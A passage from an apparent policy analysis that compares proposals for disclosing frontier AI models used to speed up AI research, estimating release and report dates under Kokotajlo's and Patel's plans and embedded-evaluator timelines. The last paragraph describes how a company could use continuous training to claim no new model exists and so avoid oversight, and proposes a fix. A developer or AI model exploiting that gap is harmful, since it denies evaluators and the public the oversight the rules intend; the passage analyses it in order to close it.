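The March date assumes that embedded evaluators need eleven weeks to investigate and publish, as METR did when it assessed Anthropic. The table's dates for Patel's amendment assume that the company wants to use the model in research as soon as possible and needs 105 days to prepare a public version, the time between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. The company would then release the model in mid-April and could start using it to build a successor in mid-July. If it still waited until September to release the model, it couldn't start building a successor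 with it until the end of November.

Kokotajlo's proposal does better than Patel's in the table because it requires only a report, which takes less time to prepare than a product. But the January date depends on the staff recognising the doubling immediately. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, so a company acting in good faith might take months to be sure. If it took three months, a public report on the speed-up would come in April and an embedded evaluator's findings in June.

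The dates under Patel's amendment would stay the same, because the company has to release the model before using it to build a successor, whether or not anyone has measured its effect. The public would have the model in April but might not know how much it could speed up research, particularly if the public version would not do any. Outsiders would at least learn from a January report on the model's test scores that it existed and was unusually strong.

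Continuous training makes every date in the table less certain. If the company improved its existing model a little each week and never announced a new one, it could argue that no waiting period had begun and that no single change was worth reporting. A rule could close this gap by counting any version as new once it beats the latest public model by a set margin on tests that evaluators run. The company would then have to keep giving evaluators access between releases, even when it said nothing important had changed.
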